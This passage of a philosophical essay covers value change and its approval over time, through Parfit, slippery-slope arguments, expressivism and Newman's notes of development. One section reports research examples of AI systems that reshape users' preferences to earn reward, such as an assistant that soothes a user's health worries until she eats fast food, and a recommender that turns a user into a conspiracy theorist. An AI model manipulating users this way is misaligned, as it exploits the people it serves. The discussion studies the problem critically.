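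Pettigrew is more willing to combine the standpoints. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding on behalf of the group. Future selves deserve some weight because they will live with the result, and past selves may deserve some if they made sacrifices for the present one. He admits that this does not settle how much weight each should get. But it explains how someone could reasonably adopt a child without much wanting one now, even though the future parent whose wishes they consider will exist only if they adopt.

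### What the Russian's wife should do

Parfit's young Russian disapproves in advance of losing his socialist ideals, but expects that if he does lose them, he will see nothing wrong with it. As Beck retells the story, the ideals do fade, and the middle-aged man asks his wife to let him revoke the gift of his estates. She refuses because she once promised never to allow this. She thinks she made the promise to the young man, who no longer exists, so nobody can release her from it, just as if he had died.

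Parfit commends the wife. Beck replies that if twenty years have made a new self of the husband, they have probably made a new self of the wife too, and she would not be bound by her predecessor's promise. If the husband has changed only partly, keeping many of his memories, projects and traits of character, he is still to some extent the man she promised and should have some power to release her. Beck adds that if the young man really has gone, she is his widow, and the document can be revoked only with the consent of his wife.

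The wife's decision is hard even without Parfit's theory of persons. The promise covers a change of mind from any cause. Suppose the husband has watched peasants on a neighbouring estate lose their new land to moneylenders within five years, and now thinks that long leases and a school would do more for peasants than giving them land. His ultimate values have not changed, and his younger self might well have agreed if he had known. Suppose instead that he has come to enjoy his horses and his house in Petersburg. His younger self feared this change, and his advance disapproval plainly applies to it.

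It seems reasonable for her to release her husband in the first case and refuse in the second. But a man who wants to keep his horses may tell her about the moneylenders, and may even believe they are his reason, so the young man had some reason to ask her to make no exceptions. He had also told her to expect her husband to be content with having changed, so the husband's contentment when he makes his request gives her almost no new evidence that the young man was wrong.

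If people disapprove of a change in advance, the change conflicts with something they value, but it isn't necessarily bad. Many slaveholders would have been appalled to learn that their grandchildren would treat black people as equals, and we don't think the grandchildren should have deferred to them. People who later approve of a change may be right that the new values are better, but the change still conflicted with the old ones.

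### Second-order preferences that stay put

Economists usually take people's tastes as given, which makes it hard for them to call any change of taste a loss, since a change that counts as a loss by the old tastes counts as a gain by the new ones. In *Preference Pollution* (2001), the economist David George appeals instead to what people want to want. He argues that markets ignore these second-order preferences and so worsen the problem of desires people would rather not have. In a later article, *Are Unpreferred Preferences Weak in Symbolic Content?* (2004), he says that market forces tend to produce too many preferences that people judge to be worse than the ones they replace.

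George's approach suggests that a person's earlier and later standpoints can agree about a change in his first-order preferences, as long as his second-order preferences do not change with them. Suppose a casino opens in a man's town. Before it opened, he had no wish to gamble and no wish to acquire one. Now he looks forward to gambling every Friday, but he still wishes he had no taste for it. Because his second-order preference has not changed, he judges the change the same way before and after it.

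Voorhoeve makes a similar point with a woman who cares only about pleasure. She plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, but by her birthday she prefers steak. It is clear which dinner is better for her, because at both times she ranks every combination of meal and taste by the pleasure it gives. Paul is a harder case because his extended preferences change along with his taste for art.

How much this reply helps depends on how often first-order preferences change without second-order preferences changing too. After a year of gambling, the gambler may come to admire people who dare to bet heavily and be proud to have become one. He then has no stable second-order preference to appeal to. A second-order preference can also be stable without being good. Larry, who is gay and wishes he were not, might keep that wish all his life and disapprove of his happiness with another man even as it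 grew.

### Judging a path from its end

Researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, have met the same problem in designing systems that can influence what their users want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It therefore soothes her worries, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt. She endorses what the assistant did, though at the start she might have found the outcome horrifying. Such training is self-ratifying, since it gives people values that lead them to approve of it.

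Carroll and colleagues use a small model to show how a system can come to favour this kind of influence even if it counts a person's satisfaction at every moment and not just at the end. In the model, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so he scores the first one the system shows him at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. The total is 100 after three rounds, so over any period longer than two rounds the system does best by converting him.

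Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but only because he starts out with sensible ones. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would make the system keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. In another example, a therapy chatbot that tries to satisfy Charlie's initial preferences may encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

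Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that designers should concern themselves with the whole path a person's preferences take. One of their requirements, reflective endorsement, is a formal version of approval in hindsight. Let τ be the path, including what the system does and how the person changes, and let θ_T be the person's preferences at the final time T. The system's behaviour is acceptable only if

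D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where D measures how dissatisfied the person is with the path when they look back on it, and ε is the most dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate. D is high if the person would then prefer some readily available revision of what happened. The aim is to avoid giving people what they want at the moment when they will later regret it.

Alice's assistant would pass if this were the only requirement. The assistant helps shape her final preferences, and the more thoroughly it changes her, the less dissatisfied she will be. The answer can also depend on the choice of T. A man whose parents made him practise the violin may resent it at ten, be grateful at twenty-five, and at fifty wish he had spent the time with his friends. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that endorsement depends on when it is evaluated. They mention the alternative of requiring it over a longer period, and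 say they chose a single endpoint for simplicity.

They also set constraints besides endorsement. A second constraint limits how far and how fast the system may move someone's preferences away from where they would have gone under a baseline such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. A third requires that the system not be expected to increase factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. Alice's assistant would violate this constraint if it soothed her by telling her that fast food is harmless. A fourth favours keeping the person's options open when it is unclear what they want.

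The remaining constraint, inner coherence, works much like George's reply. It limits conflict between a person's momentary wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and abstract values. If Alice's appetite for fast food grows while her commitment to her health stays the same, the two will conflict, and the constraint can be used to detect this. But if the assistant gradually weakens her commitment at the same rate as her appetite grows, there may be little conflict at any time. An assistant that did this slowly, without telling her anything false or closing off her options, might satisfy all five constraints, because none of them directly depends on what Alice thought of the change before it began. The limit on influence uses a baseline, but only to measure the size of a change, regardless of whether she wanted it.

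Designers could also require the person to approve in advance. Carroll and colleagues consider an even stricter rule, under which a system may influence people only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences they could come to have. Doing nothing always meets this standard, and Kanwal and Tran object that a system following the rule would often do nothing. For example, the rule could stop an assistant from helping a smoker quit if he might become proud of smoking.

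## Long series of small approved changes

Alice wanted her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Requiring her approval in advance would not necessarily protect her, because the assistant could ask her to approve a series of small changes. In January it asks whether she would like to worry slightly less about one takeaway a week, and she says that would be a relief. In March, when one takeaway no longer bothers her, it asks about two. She may approve every change before it happens and still end the year with an attitude to food that she would have refused outright in January.

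Approval of changes in values is not transitive, because people judge each change by the values they hold at the time. Someone with values V0 may approve of changing to V1 and, once they hold V1, approve of changing to V2, even though they would have rejected V2 when they held V0.

Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how much people think their society owes to the sick who cannot pay. At 100, everyone gets whatever treatment would help them, and at 0, hospitals turn away anyone without money. The first generation stands at 90 and would be horrified by anything at 20 or below, where people die of appendicitis because they cannot pay for treatment. Every generation, including the first, accepts a shift of up to 5 points from its own position. If each generation moves down by 5 points, people stand at 90 − 5n after n changes.

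The first generation accepts the children's 85. The children accept the grandchildren's 80, but the first generation does not, so even with two changes, approval of each step does not imply approval of the total. After fourteen changes, or about 350 years, people are at 20 and hold values the first generation abhorred, though nobody approved a change of more than 5 points.

Every generation in the example has the same higher-order value, that a shift of up to 5 points is acceptable. This value does not stop the decline because each generation measures the 5 points from its own starting point. If they had all measured from the original 90, no generation could have gone below 85.

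The example also depends on a steady push in one direction. If each generation were equally likely to move 5 points up or down, many of the moves would cancel out. Ignoring the ends of the scale, the typical distance from the start after n changes would be 5√n, which is about 19 points after fourteen changes. The typical distance would reach 70 points only after 196 changes, or nearly 5,000 years. So a long series of small changes is more worrying when, for example, someone profits from each one.

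A single person with fixed values can run into similar trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses series of choices that serve a person badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. *Vague Projects* examines one such case, in which a "self-torturer" wears a device that passes an electric current through her. She earns money each time she turns the current up, and each increase is too small to feel, but she can never turn it down again. Each increase seems worth the money, yet she ends up in such pain that she would gladly be poor again to be free of it. Unlike the generation at 20, which may feel no regret, she knows that something has gone wrong because she disliked pain all along.

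### Gandhi and the pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) describes someone offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he does not want people to die. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to kill anybody and could give the money to charity, perhaps saving some lives. He can take the same deal again as often as he likes.

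After careful thought, Gandhi might decide to take five pills for $5 million and then stop, because he needs at least 95% of his original pacifism to be certain that he will keep pursuing his ideals. But by the time he decides about the sixth pill, he is at 95% and cares a little less about pacifism. Alexander supposes that each version of Gandhi is comfortable becoming 5% more murderous, but no more. So at 95% he takes five more pills to reach 90%, at 90% he does the same, and eventually he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

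Each pill weakens Gandhi's reluctance to kill and also changes his view of how much of that reluctance he can safely lose. Alexander thinks real slippery slopes resemble the story when changing a rule also changes people's opinions about how the rules should change. He suggests that the Catholic Church may defend some traditional practices for this reason, fearing that people who give up one will respect tradition less and want to give up others.

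Gandhi could refuse the first pill, but he would be turning down a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly anyone could detect. Alexander proposes that he fix a stopping point in advance, for example by swearing an oath to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. He then collects $5 million and stays at 95%. The original Gandhi has to make this arrangement, because the Gandhi at 95% would rather set the stopping point at 90%.

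Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on an option because it stands out. The limit may be arbitrary, but it helps if it is conspicuous. In Alexander's other example, he is playing a computer game and has work in the morning. At midnight ten more minutes seem harmless, and they seem just as harmless at 12:10. But midnight is a round number, and if he plays past it he has no equally obvious place to stop. He can therefore see his options as stopping at midnight or probably playing all night, so he turns off the computer.

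### How one decision changes attitudes to the next

The laws that voters pass can change what they think of later proposals. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) uses "slippery slope" for any situation in which a decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about B, which you oppose. This can happen even when there is a good distinction between A and B, because other people may not respect it.

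One way A can lead to B is by changing attitudes. People often treat the existence of a law as evidence that the thinking behind it is sound. Someone who knows little about the drug peyote can reasonably infer that it is dangerous from the fact that Congress banned it, presumably after consulting experts. Volokh thinks people do the same with moral questions they have not had time to study. In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed the police to record, without a warrant, the numbers a person dialled. When Congress considered similar tracking of email and web browsing in 2001, most people on both sides took the telephone ruling for granted and argued about how similar the internet was. They had also forgotten one of the Court's reasons, that telephone users know the company records the numbers they call.

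A decision can also make the next one look moderate. Volokh cites an experiment in which half the participants preferred a mid-level camera to a cheap one. When another group could also choose an expensive camera, more than two and a half times as many people chose the mid-level one as the cheap one. Likewise, a ban on all handguns looks extreme beside a ban on small, cheap ones, but once the smaller ban is law, the handgun ban becomes the compromise between the status quo and a ban on all firearms. In the example of the sick, 80 is a radical proposal to people at 90, but it may sound like common sense to people at 85 who are also hearing proposals for 75.

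Volokh conjectures that attitudes are more likely to shift in these ways when people have no strong views on a question, find it complicated and trust the lawmakers who decided it. He says this is plausible but unproven. If he is right, a society may be less vulnerable to gradual change in its views on torture than on data protection.

Volokh does not assume that people who change their minds like this are making a mistake. Voters who oppose a broad market in human organs might allow a limited one, see that it works well and drop their objection to the broad one. Some people would call this learning, and others desensitization. Volokh thinks someone can reasonably support a first step while opposing the change it might lead to, if they doubt their own judgment about that later change and are fairly confident that whatever persuades other voters would persuade them too.

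The second condition needs tightening when the voters' own values may change. Gandhi can be certain that taking five pills will persuade him to take more, but that gives him no reason to trust his judgment after taking them. The condition should require that people expect to be persuaded by something they would already recognize as a good reason, such as finding that donors stay healthy and that nobody pressured them to sell. If voters accept the broader market only because they have grown used to seeing advertisements for kidneys, they have not learned anything about whether that market is right.

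### Each step, the whole path or the endpoint

In the numerical example, each generation only tolerates the next change. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, describes a series in which each person wants the next change. He is criticizing a proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be, and he uses his own values to imagine where this might lead. The first Armstrong wants to be more altruistic. The second makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and cares more about animals. The third sees no reason to favour humans and cares equally about all sentient creatures. Because sentience is hard to define, the fourth extends his concern to all living things, and because viruses blur the boundary of life, the fifth includes everything worthwhile, such as art. The sixth decides that there may be beauty in anything and values everything.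 The seventh is distressed that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks, so he resolves to destroy all life and keep whatever remains in stasis.

Most of these steps follow a standard that many people accept, that moral concern should widen. Like other directional standards, it sets a direction but no stopping point. In the comments on the post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines showing the series to an AI as an example of what it should avoid. The AI asks which transition was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. One commenter chooses the first step, arguing that "more altruism" is too vague to preserve anybody's values. Another chooses the last, arguing that the earlier ones at least have reasons behind them.

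To say that a person now approves a whole series of future changes, we have to decide whether she must approve each step, the path as a whole or the endpoint. A good answer should rule out Gandhi's decline without ruling out a good education. Vratko Polak, another commenter on Armstrong's post, imagines children who foresee that they will care more about work and less about play, and who try to find a safe solution to the "problem of growing up". Suppose a girl of eight loves sweets, cartoons and beating her brother at cards, and that at every age she looks forward to being a little older. Thirty years later she loves nursing, long novels and her garden and, like the gallery visitor, has kept none of her original tastes.

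If a series of changes is acceptable whenever the person approves each step as they come to it, then both the girl's education and Gandhi's decline are acceptable, since Gandhi was content with each batch of five pills before he took it.

Requiring people to approve the endpoint in advance stops Gandhi, and it stops the generations long before the 20th. But under the same rule, the girl may look at the nurse with her garden and decide never to grow up. One of Armstrong's commenters adds that a deeply racist person would never approve a non-racist version of his values. Another, Lukas Gloor, imagines a white man in the eighteenth century who opposes rights for black people because rights for women would come next. The man correctly foresees an endpoint he dislikes, but he has not gone through the arguments that lead to it.

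One commenter's compromise would let people's values move only two or three steps from where they are now, but would also let people change the limit later. With steps of 5 points, the generations could go from 90 to 80 or 75, but people at 75 would then decide whether to extend the limit. They might extend it for the same reason that the Gandhi at 95% takes more pills.

Approval of the whole path handles both cases better. Someone who judges by V0 considers the entire series, including what causes each change. Gandhi can see that chemicals alone will change his mind, and he refuses. The girl learns that she will tire of cartoons because she will have seen hundreds of them and found stories she likes more, and that she will come to love nursing by being good at it. She may accept these changes even though the result looked dull on its own. Judging the path also gives people grounds to object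 to Armstrong's series. As one commenter points out, deciding to value "all worthwhile things" is circular, and the first Armstrong could have noticed that.

Nobody can see three centuries of moral change in advance, and explaining a path to people may move them along it. Another commenter suggests letting the first and seventh Armstrongs argue, and accepting the seventh's values if he convinces the first. Someone asks in reply whether hypnosis or clever manipulation would count as convincing him. Even an honest explanation can take so long that the listener has become a different person by the time they approve. The girl, for example, may not understand what is good about nursing until she has been a nurse for years.

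People can approve some kinds of step in advance, such as changes that come from evidence or experience, and rule out others, such as changes that come from propaganda. This covers paths they cannot foresee, but it is weaker than approving a path they have seen. A series of bad arguments can look like reasoning to the people who follow it. Armstrong would give the seventh version's values no credit for having developed from his own, and wants his initial values to prevail wherever the conflict is large.

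### The cost of a fixed stopping point

The numerical example also works in reverse. A society that starts at 20 and moves up by 5 points a generation reaches 90 after fourteen changes. Its first generation may abhor the result, because it thinks that taxing healthy people to treat strangers is theft. If that generation had fixed a limit at 25, it would have kept its descendants from an improvement, because a limit on distance blocks improvements as well as declines of the same size.

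Something like this happened with the law on homosexuality in Vermont. The state repealed a law against oral sex in 1977, banned discrimination based on sexual orientation in 1991 and removed the barriers to adoption by same-sex couples in 1996. In 1999 its supreme court relied partly on these decisions when it ruled that same-sex couples must have all or most of the benefits of marriage. Volokh notes that people had earlier ridiculed the idea that a hate-crime law could lead to acceptance of gay marriage. A Vermonter who supported the repeal in 1977 but dreaded same-sex marriage would have had good reason to want a fixed stopping point, though many people are now glad that there wasn't one.

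Having no limits can also cause problems because, as Volokh points out, people may reject a decision that most of them consider good if they fear what it will lead to. For example, a secure constitutional right to own guns might make gun owners more willing to accept modest regulation, since they would have less reason to fear a total ban. A limit can therefore make early steps easier to take while ruling out later ones. The strictest limits, such as a constitutional clause that nobody may amend, rule out those later steps whatever people learn.

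One way to reduce the drawbacks of a fixed limit is to decide in advance what would justify moving it. *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* (2019) recommends choosing the threshold for breaking a rule at the same time as the rule. Gandhi could swear not to take a sixth pill unless three pacifist friends who had never taken one agreed to it. A society cannot easily do the same, because after a century everyone who held the original values is dead.

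A commenter on the same post objects that such fences reinforce the position people's present values favour but not the values themselves, so if the values change anyway, the fence hurts people who now hold different ones without having prevented the change. The post's author replies that following a rule builds a habit, which does strengthen the value. The commenter accepts that this probably happens but thinks the coercion is more prominent, because people who need discipline to follow a rule almost by definition have values that already conflict with it.

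The objection applies to Parfit's young Russian but not to Gandhi. Gandhi's oath stops him from taking the pills that would change him, whereas the Russian's document could give away his land when he was older but could not keep him a socialist. Most limits that one generation sets for another are more like the document. A law that held spending on the sick at the level people wanted when they stood at 85 would bind the hospitals, but it would not stop the taxpayers' grandchildren from resenting the cost. *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* recommends fences mainly for commitments to oneself and advises against relying on them when making rules for other people, who include later generations.

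## Whether the standards for improvement can themselves be mistaken

When one generation limits how far the values of later generations may change, or hopes they will change in a certain direction, it relies on its own view of improvement, which could be wrong. Suppose Arthur, the headmaster of a boarding school in 1900, canes boys for lying and thinks it does them good. He also believes that people's moral judgment improves as they grow firmer, and that pity for a boy about to be caned is a weakness a good master learns to overcome. His sister Edith thinks that caning is cruel, and that people judge better when they can imagine what others feel.

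People can use some of their standards to correct others. Edith may notice that she sympathizes with boys who cry but hardly at all with sullen ones. Since she also values fairness, she decides that her sympathy needs correcting. A harder case is a standard that its holder would never correct, because they would not count any change to it as an improvement. For example, if pity ever made Arthur doubt caning, he would conclude that he was going soft.

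### Doubting one's own moral view

Whether we could be in Arthur's position ourselves became a particular problem for expressivism, the theory that moral judgments express attitudes, such as disapproval, and do not describe facts. On this view, when Edith says that caning is wrong, she expresses her disapproval of it. Some early expressivists concluded that such statements are neither true nor false. Blackburn wanted to keep the ordinary ways of talking, and he called his project quasi-realism because it aims to let expressivists say what moral realists say. Moral realists believe in moral facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes.

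On Blackburn's view, calling a claim true just repeats it, so "it is true that caning is wrong" expresses the same disapproval as "caning is wrong". Edith can also say that caning would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, which expresses her disapproval of caning in all circumstances, including those in which she would approve of it.

Other people's mistakes are easy to explain, because when Edith calls Arthur mistaken, she simply rejects his view. It is less clear what she expresses when she says her own view might be mistaken. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn suggested that she can think about qualities she admires, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. She knows that people who lack them form bad opinions, and it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt herself. So when she worries that she is wrong about caning, she worries that she would change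 her mind if she had more of these qualities.

In *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, Bex-Priestley (2018) imagines a hall of people ordered by how informed and sensitive they are. Edith's ideal might be Irene, who stands far ahead of her. But Irene may have an ideal of her own, and if Edith trusts Irene's judgment, she should trust Irene's view of what would improve it. The series might go on forever, loop back on itself, or end with someone who would change nothing about her own outlook. That person's contentment does not prove that she judges well, since many stubborn people would change nothing either.

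### Views that no approved change would overturn

Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argued that Blackburn's account explains many of our moral doubts but fails for the most serious kind. He calls a view stable if no change that its holder would endorse as an improvement would lead them to give it up. Someone whose view is both stable and mistaken is in fundamental moral error. Suppose Edith is an expressivist. The argument then goes as follows:

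1. Arthur's approval of caning is stable, because he counts a change as an improvement only if it makes him firmer.
2. Edith disapproves of caning, so she judges that Arthur is mistaken. She can therefore accept that another person's stable view may be wrong.
3. Suppose Edith's own view is stable too. Then no improving change would lead her to give it up.
4. On Blackburn's account, her view is mistaken only if some improving change would lead her to give it up.
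5. So her view cannot be both stable and mistaken, and she can know this without examining it.

Edith has a guarantee against a kind of error that she attributes to Arthur, and this looks like the smugness Blackburn wanted to avoid. But she can rule out only being so cut off from the moral truth that no revision she would endorse could bring her to it. She may not know which of her views are stable, and any that are not could be wrong. Arthur could claim the same guarantee for himself if he became an expressivist.

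The argument depends on what it means for a view to survive a series of changes. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, points out that a person might judge the changes by the standards they hold now, at the end, or at each stage. He thinks the argument needs the third reading, because only that one leaves the person no rational way to abandon the view.

If being mistaken just means being open to revision through changes one would want at every stage, then the first Armstrong in the series of seven was mistaken to think it would be terrible to destroy all life, since he could reach the opposite view that way. Most of us would say instead that something had gone wrong with the series.

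### Improvements that a person could not recognize

Blackburn replied in 2009 that the argument uses "improving change" in two senses. A view is stable if it would survive every change its holder would *recognize* as an improvement, but mistaken if it would not survive some change that *is* an improvement. He accepted that a view is true if no actual improvement would undermine it, but denied that it is true whenever it would survive every improvement its holder could recognize. For example, more sympathy would improve Arthur's judgment, though he would see it as weakness. Edith can suppose that she too would misjudge some improvement, so steps 3 and 4 no longer conflict.

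Ridge agrees that the original argument switches between the two senses, but he thinks Blackburn still has to explain what Edith is thinking when she thinks her view might be both stable and mistaken. Sebastian Köhler made the same demand in 2015. As Bex-Priestley presents his argument, Edith can easily think this about Arthur. She believes that nothing Arthur would count as an improvement would change his mind, and she approves of a kind of judge who might disagree with him. But in her own case, the changes she approves of are the ones she considers improvements, so to think it about herself she would have to believe both that these changes will not alter her view and that they might.

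Beddor's *Fallibility for Expressivists* raises a further difficulty. Blackburn said that if a belief is false, one available improvement is to replace it with the truth. It follows that a belief that survives every improvement is true, but only because Blackburn is now explaining improvement in terms of avoiding error, when he had already explained error in terms of improvement. Edith cannot use this explanation to check her standards, because she would first have to know which of her beliefs are false.

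### How certain a person can be

Ridge's own answer relies on the difference between "would" and "could". You can think that a pen would fall if you dropped it and, unless you are absolutely certain of this, also that it could fail to fall. Similarly, Edith can think that no improvement would change her mind about caning, and also that one could. If she were certain that none could, she would have to regard her view as immune to error, though she could still call Arthur's equally certain view mistaken. Ridge concedes this but blames her certainty. He thinks nobody should be that certain even that pleasure is sometimes good for its own sake, because intelligent philosophers have argued that nothing is good at all.

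Gamester (2021) replies in *Fallibility without Facts* that this explains the wrong thought. You can believe both that the pen would fall and that it could fail to, but you cannot believe that it could both fall and not fall. Likewise, Edith can believe both that her view is stable and that it could be mistaken, but she cannot make sense of a situation in which it is both stable and mistaken. Bex-Priestley reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that even if Edith is not certain that any of her views are stable, an expressivist has to accept that if one of them is stable, it is true, which no realist would accept.

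Beddor proposes that "I might be mistaken" simply expresses less than full confidence. Suppose Edith is 95% confident that caning is wrong, and would be 99% confident if she assumed that her view would survive every improvement in her thinking. The remaining 1% is her doubt that even a surviving view would be right. These levels of confidence are consistent. Beddor accepts that Edith could not rationally be certain that caning is wrong and also say that she might be mistaken.

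Expressivists therefore need to explain what moral confidence is. It cannot just be strength of disapproval, because someone can be sure that a thing is slightly wrong, or unsure whether it is very wrong. Beddor takes up a suggestion from Andrew Sepielli that separates confidence from degree of wrongness. In a simplified version, Edith is confident that caning is slightly wrong if she strongly approves of blaming Arthur mildly. She is moderately confident that it is very wrong if she moderately approves of blaming him severely. I think this shows that Edith's doubt can be coherent, but not what would make it correct.

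### Whether the asymmetry matters

In *Gibbardian Humility*, Lenman (2014) treats smugness as a vice in how people talk to one another. Its opposite is having so little confidence in one's convictions that anybody can talk one out of them. He thinks people avoid smugness if they demand no more openness from others than they bring themselves. Edith can do this by listening to Arthur as seriously as she wants him to listen to her, whatever expressivism implies about her stable views.

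He also imagines the Others, clever beings in a remote galaxy whose morality we would find strange and perhaps horrible, and whom none of our arguments could persuade. He sees no point in calling them wrong. He concedes that on his view moral truth is only modestly objective, and not objective enough for anyone to be cut off from it in the way Egan imagines. Gamester asks what he would say if the Others came to Earth. Distant generations raise a related problem. Arthur cannot show boys at the school a century later the openness he might show Edith because, unlike her, they cannot answer him.

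Bex-Priestley accepts that he must believe he could correct his moral mistakes by changes he would approve of, but he denies that this guarantee does any harm. He considers a perfectly consistent Caligula who thinks it right to torture people and would still think so after any change he approved of. Bex-Priestley prefers to say that Caligula is wrong, and cut off from the truth in a way that he himself is not, rather than that such a person is impossible because everyone would eventually agree, or that Caligula's judgments are true for Caligula. Bex-Priestley can still doubt every one of his own moral opinions and learn from people who judge better than he does.

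Gamester thinks this is reasonable towards people whose outlook is worse by one's own standards, but arbitrary towards people whose outlook is no worse. His own theory uses higher-order norms. One outlook is reachable from another if a person could get there by a series of steps, each of which they would count as an improvement at the time. A belief is stable at an outlook if it belongs to that outlook and to every outlook reachable from it. Roughly, a moral belief is determinately correct if people who start from any reasonable outlook, and keep improving by their own standards, can always reach a point at which the belief is stable. If two reasonable outlooks lead to opposite stable beliefs, the question has no determinate answer.

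This removes the asymmetry between Edith and anyone she would regard as reasonable after enough such inquiry. Gamester admits that, on this theory, she cannot suppose that the inquiry might lead her to a determinately wrong answer unless she supposes that expressivism is false. Her own standards also determine which outlooks count as reasonable. She may exclude Arthur for lacking imagination, but he could use the same theory to exclude her for lacking firmness.

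### A school that admires hardness

Bex-Priestley says that he must check whether other people, including his own past and future selves, are cut off from the truth. A generation in his position has no guarantee that its successors will be able to correct their mistakes.

Suppose Arthur's pupils become the next masters at the school, their own pupils succeed them, and all of them believe that judgment improves as it grows firmer. Arthur canes boys for lying. The next masters also cane them for laziness, and the masters after that for bad Latin. Each generation thinks itself wiser than the last, and Arthur would agree, since he hoped his successors would be firmer than he was. The changes therefore have approval both in advance and in hindsight.

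Asking people to approve the whole path in advance would have stopped the decline in care for the sick, but it does not help here. Arthur could foresee the whole path, including the eight-year-olds who get the cane for a wrong verb, and be proud of it, because the standard he judges it by is mistaken.

The same standard would lead the masters to reject a real improvement. A young master sits up all night with a sick boy he caned that morning, and finds that he cannot cane a boy again. His colleagues say he has lost his nerve, and he may agree with them. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is in this position when he decides not to betray Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and concludes that he will go to hell for it.

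Blackburn speaks of a "Christian paradox", and Christian writers have long described one in which people feel more sinful as they become holier. Teresa of Ávila compared the soul to water in a glass, which looks clear until sunlight shows that it is full of specks. The reverse happened in the spiral of decline, where the journalist grew more pleased with himself as he got worse. An institution can also seem worse as it improves. If the school gave up the cane and began asking boys how they were treated, it would hear about bullying that Arthur never knew of. A governor who compared the school's new records with Arthur's might conclude that it had become crueller.

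Regret seemed to be better evidence than approval because we assumed that people seldom regret changes for the better. The paradox gives us reason to be careful about what we count as regret. Teresa thought worse of herself, but she would not have wanted to go back to seeing clear water. The masters at the reformed school may be ashamed of what they have learned and still want to keep asking. So asking people whether they would undo a change is more useful than asking whether they have thought well of themselves since. But this question does not help with the young master, who may wish he had his nerve back because he still judges himself by the school's standard.

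### Whether it helps to be a realist

A moral realist can say that the masters' standard is mistaken because it favours cruelty, and that cruelty is wrong even if every revision the masters would endorse leads them to more of it. If Edith is a realist, she can also suppose that her own stable views are false in the same way Arthur's are. Ridge notes that Derek Parfit and Thomas Scanlon both thought a version of Egan's objection was especially strong against expressivism.

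Realism makes it easier to say that standards for improvement could be at fault, but it does little to help anyone detect the fault. Whether Edith is a realist or an expressivist, she would test her standards by gathering information, looking for inconsistencies, imagining what the boys feel and listening to people who disagree with her. If the fault itself makes her do these things badly, believing in moral facts will not alert her to it. Arthur may well be a realist, since many headmasters in 1900 would have said they were enforcing God's law.

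Realists sometimes add that people can perceive moral facts by intuition, and that this intuition might correct their mistakes when other methods fail. Gamester doubts that such a faculty exists. Even if it does, Arthur and Edith feel equally sure, and neither can tell from that feeling alone whose intuition is working.

Realism may make doubt harder to answer. Lenman discusses Sharon Street's argument from evolution's influence on our moral attitudes. If evolution did not favour attitudes that match independent moral facts, we have no reason to think that ours do. If it did, realists must explain how, and Street thinks the claim that it did is scientifically indefensible. According to Bex-Priestley, expressivists have less need to worry because they cannot coherently think of themselves as hopelessly cut off from the truth. But this reassurance is not evidence of good judgment, since Caligula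 could have it too if he were an expressivist.

The two theories may also be closer than the dispute suggests. Reductive realists hold that moral properties are nothing over and above properties of other kinds, and critics often say that this allows two people who disagree to both be right. In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) argues that reductive realists can answer this objection by responding as many expressivists do, and that the difference that then remains between the two views is unimportant.

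Realists and expressivists can both test the factual beliefs behind a standard. Arthur thinks that boys lie less after being caned. If he kept records and found that they lie more, he would have a reason other than pity to doubt the cane. He could also examine how he treats his critics. He dismisses the boys as childish, their mothers as sentimental and the young master as weak. Dismissing some people is not always a fault, since Edith also dismisses those who enjoy watching a beating. But Arthur's only evidence that the young master is weak is the man's refusal to keep using the cane. Arthur would not accept the same reasoning from a boy accused of cheating who called every witness a liar for testifying against him.

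## Religious and constitutional rules about permitted change

Arthur and his colleagues never wrote down how discipline at their school might change, so the young master had nothing to appeal to when they said he had lost his nerve. Some churches and states do write down rules for how they may change. These rules are among the clearest examples of higher-order values stated in advance, and some are old enough to show how they work in practice.

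### Newman's seven marks

In 1845 John Henry Newman was an Anglican clergyman about to become a Roman Catholic. One obstacle was that Rome taught many things that the first Christians do not seem to have taught, and Protestants called these additions corruptions. In *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine*, Newman argued that the additions had grown naturally out of the original faith. To support this, he needed a way to tell growth from corruption. He proposed seven tests, which he later called "notes", and the revised chapter *Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions* gives them as follows:

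1. Preservation of type: the thing keeps its essential character. A child grows into an adult, but a young bird does not grow into a fish.
2. Continuity of principles: doctrines may grow, but the principles behind their growth stay the same.
3. Power of assimilation: a living idea absorbs material from outside without losing its identity.
4. Logical sequence: people can see afterwards that the later belief follows from the earlier one, even if nobody reasoned it out at the time.
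5. Anticipation of its future: hints of the later belief appear early. The first monks worked mainly with their hands, but the author of the first monastic rule wanted a library in every house, so the scholarly monks of later centuries had not betrayed the idea.
6. Conservative action upon its past: the new belief adds to the old ones and protects them, and does not reverse them.
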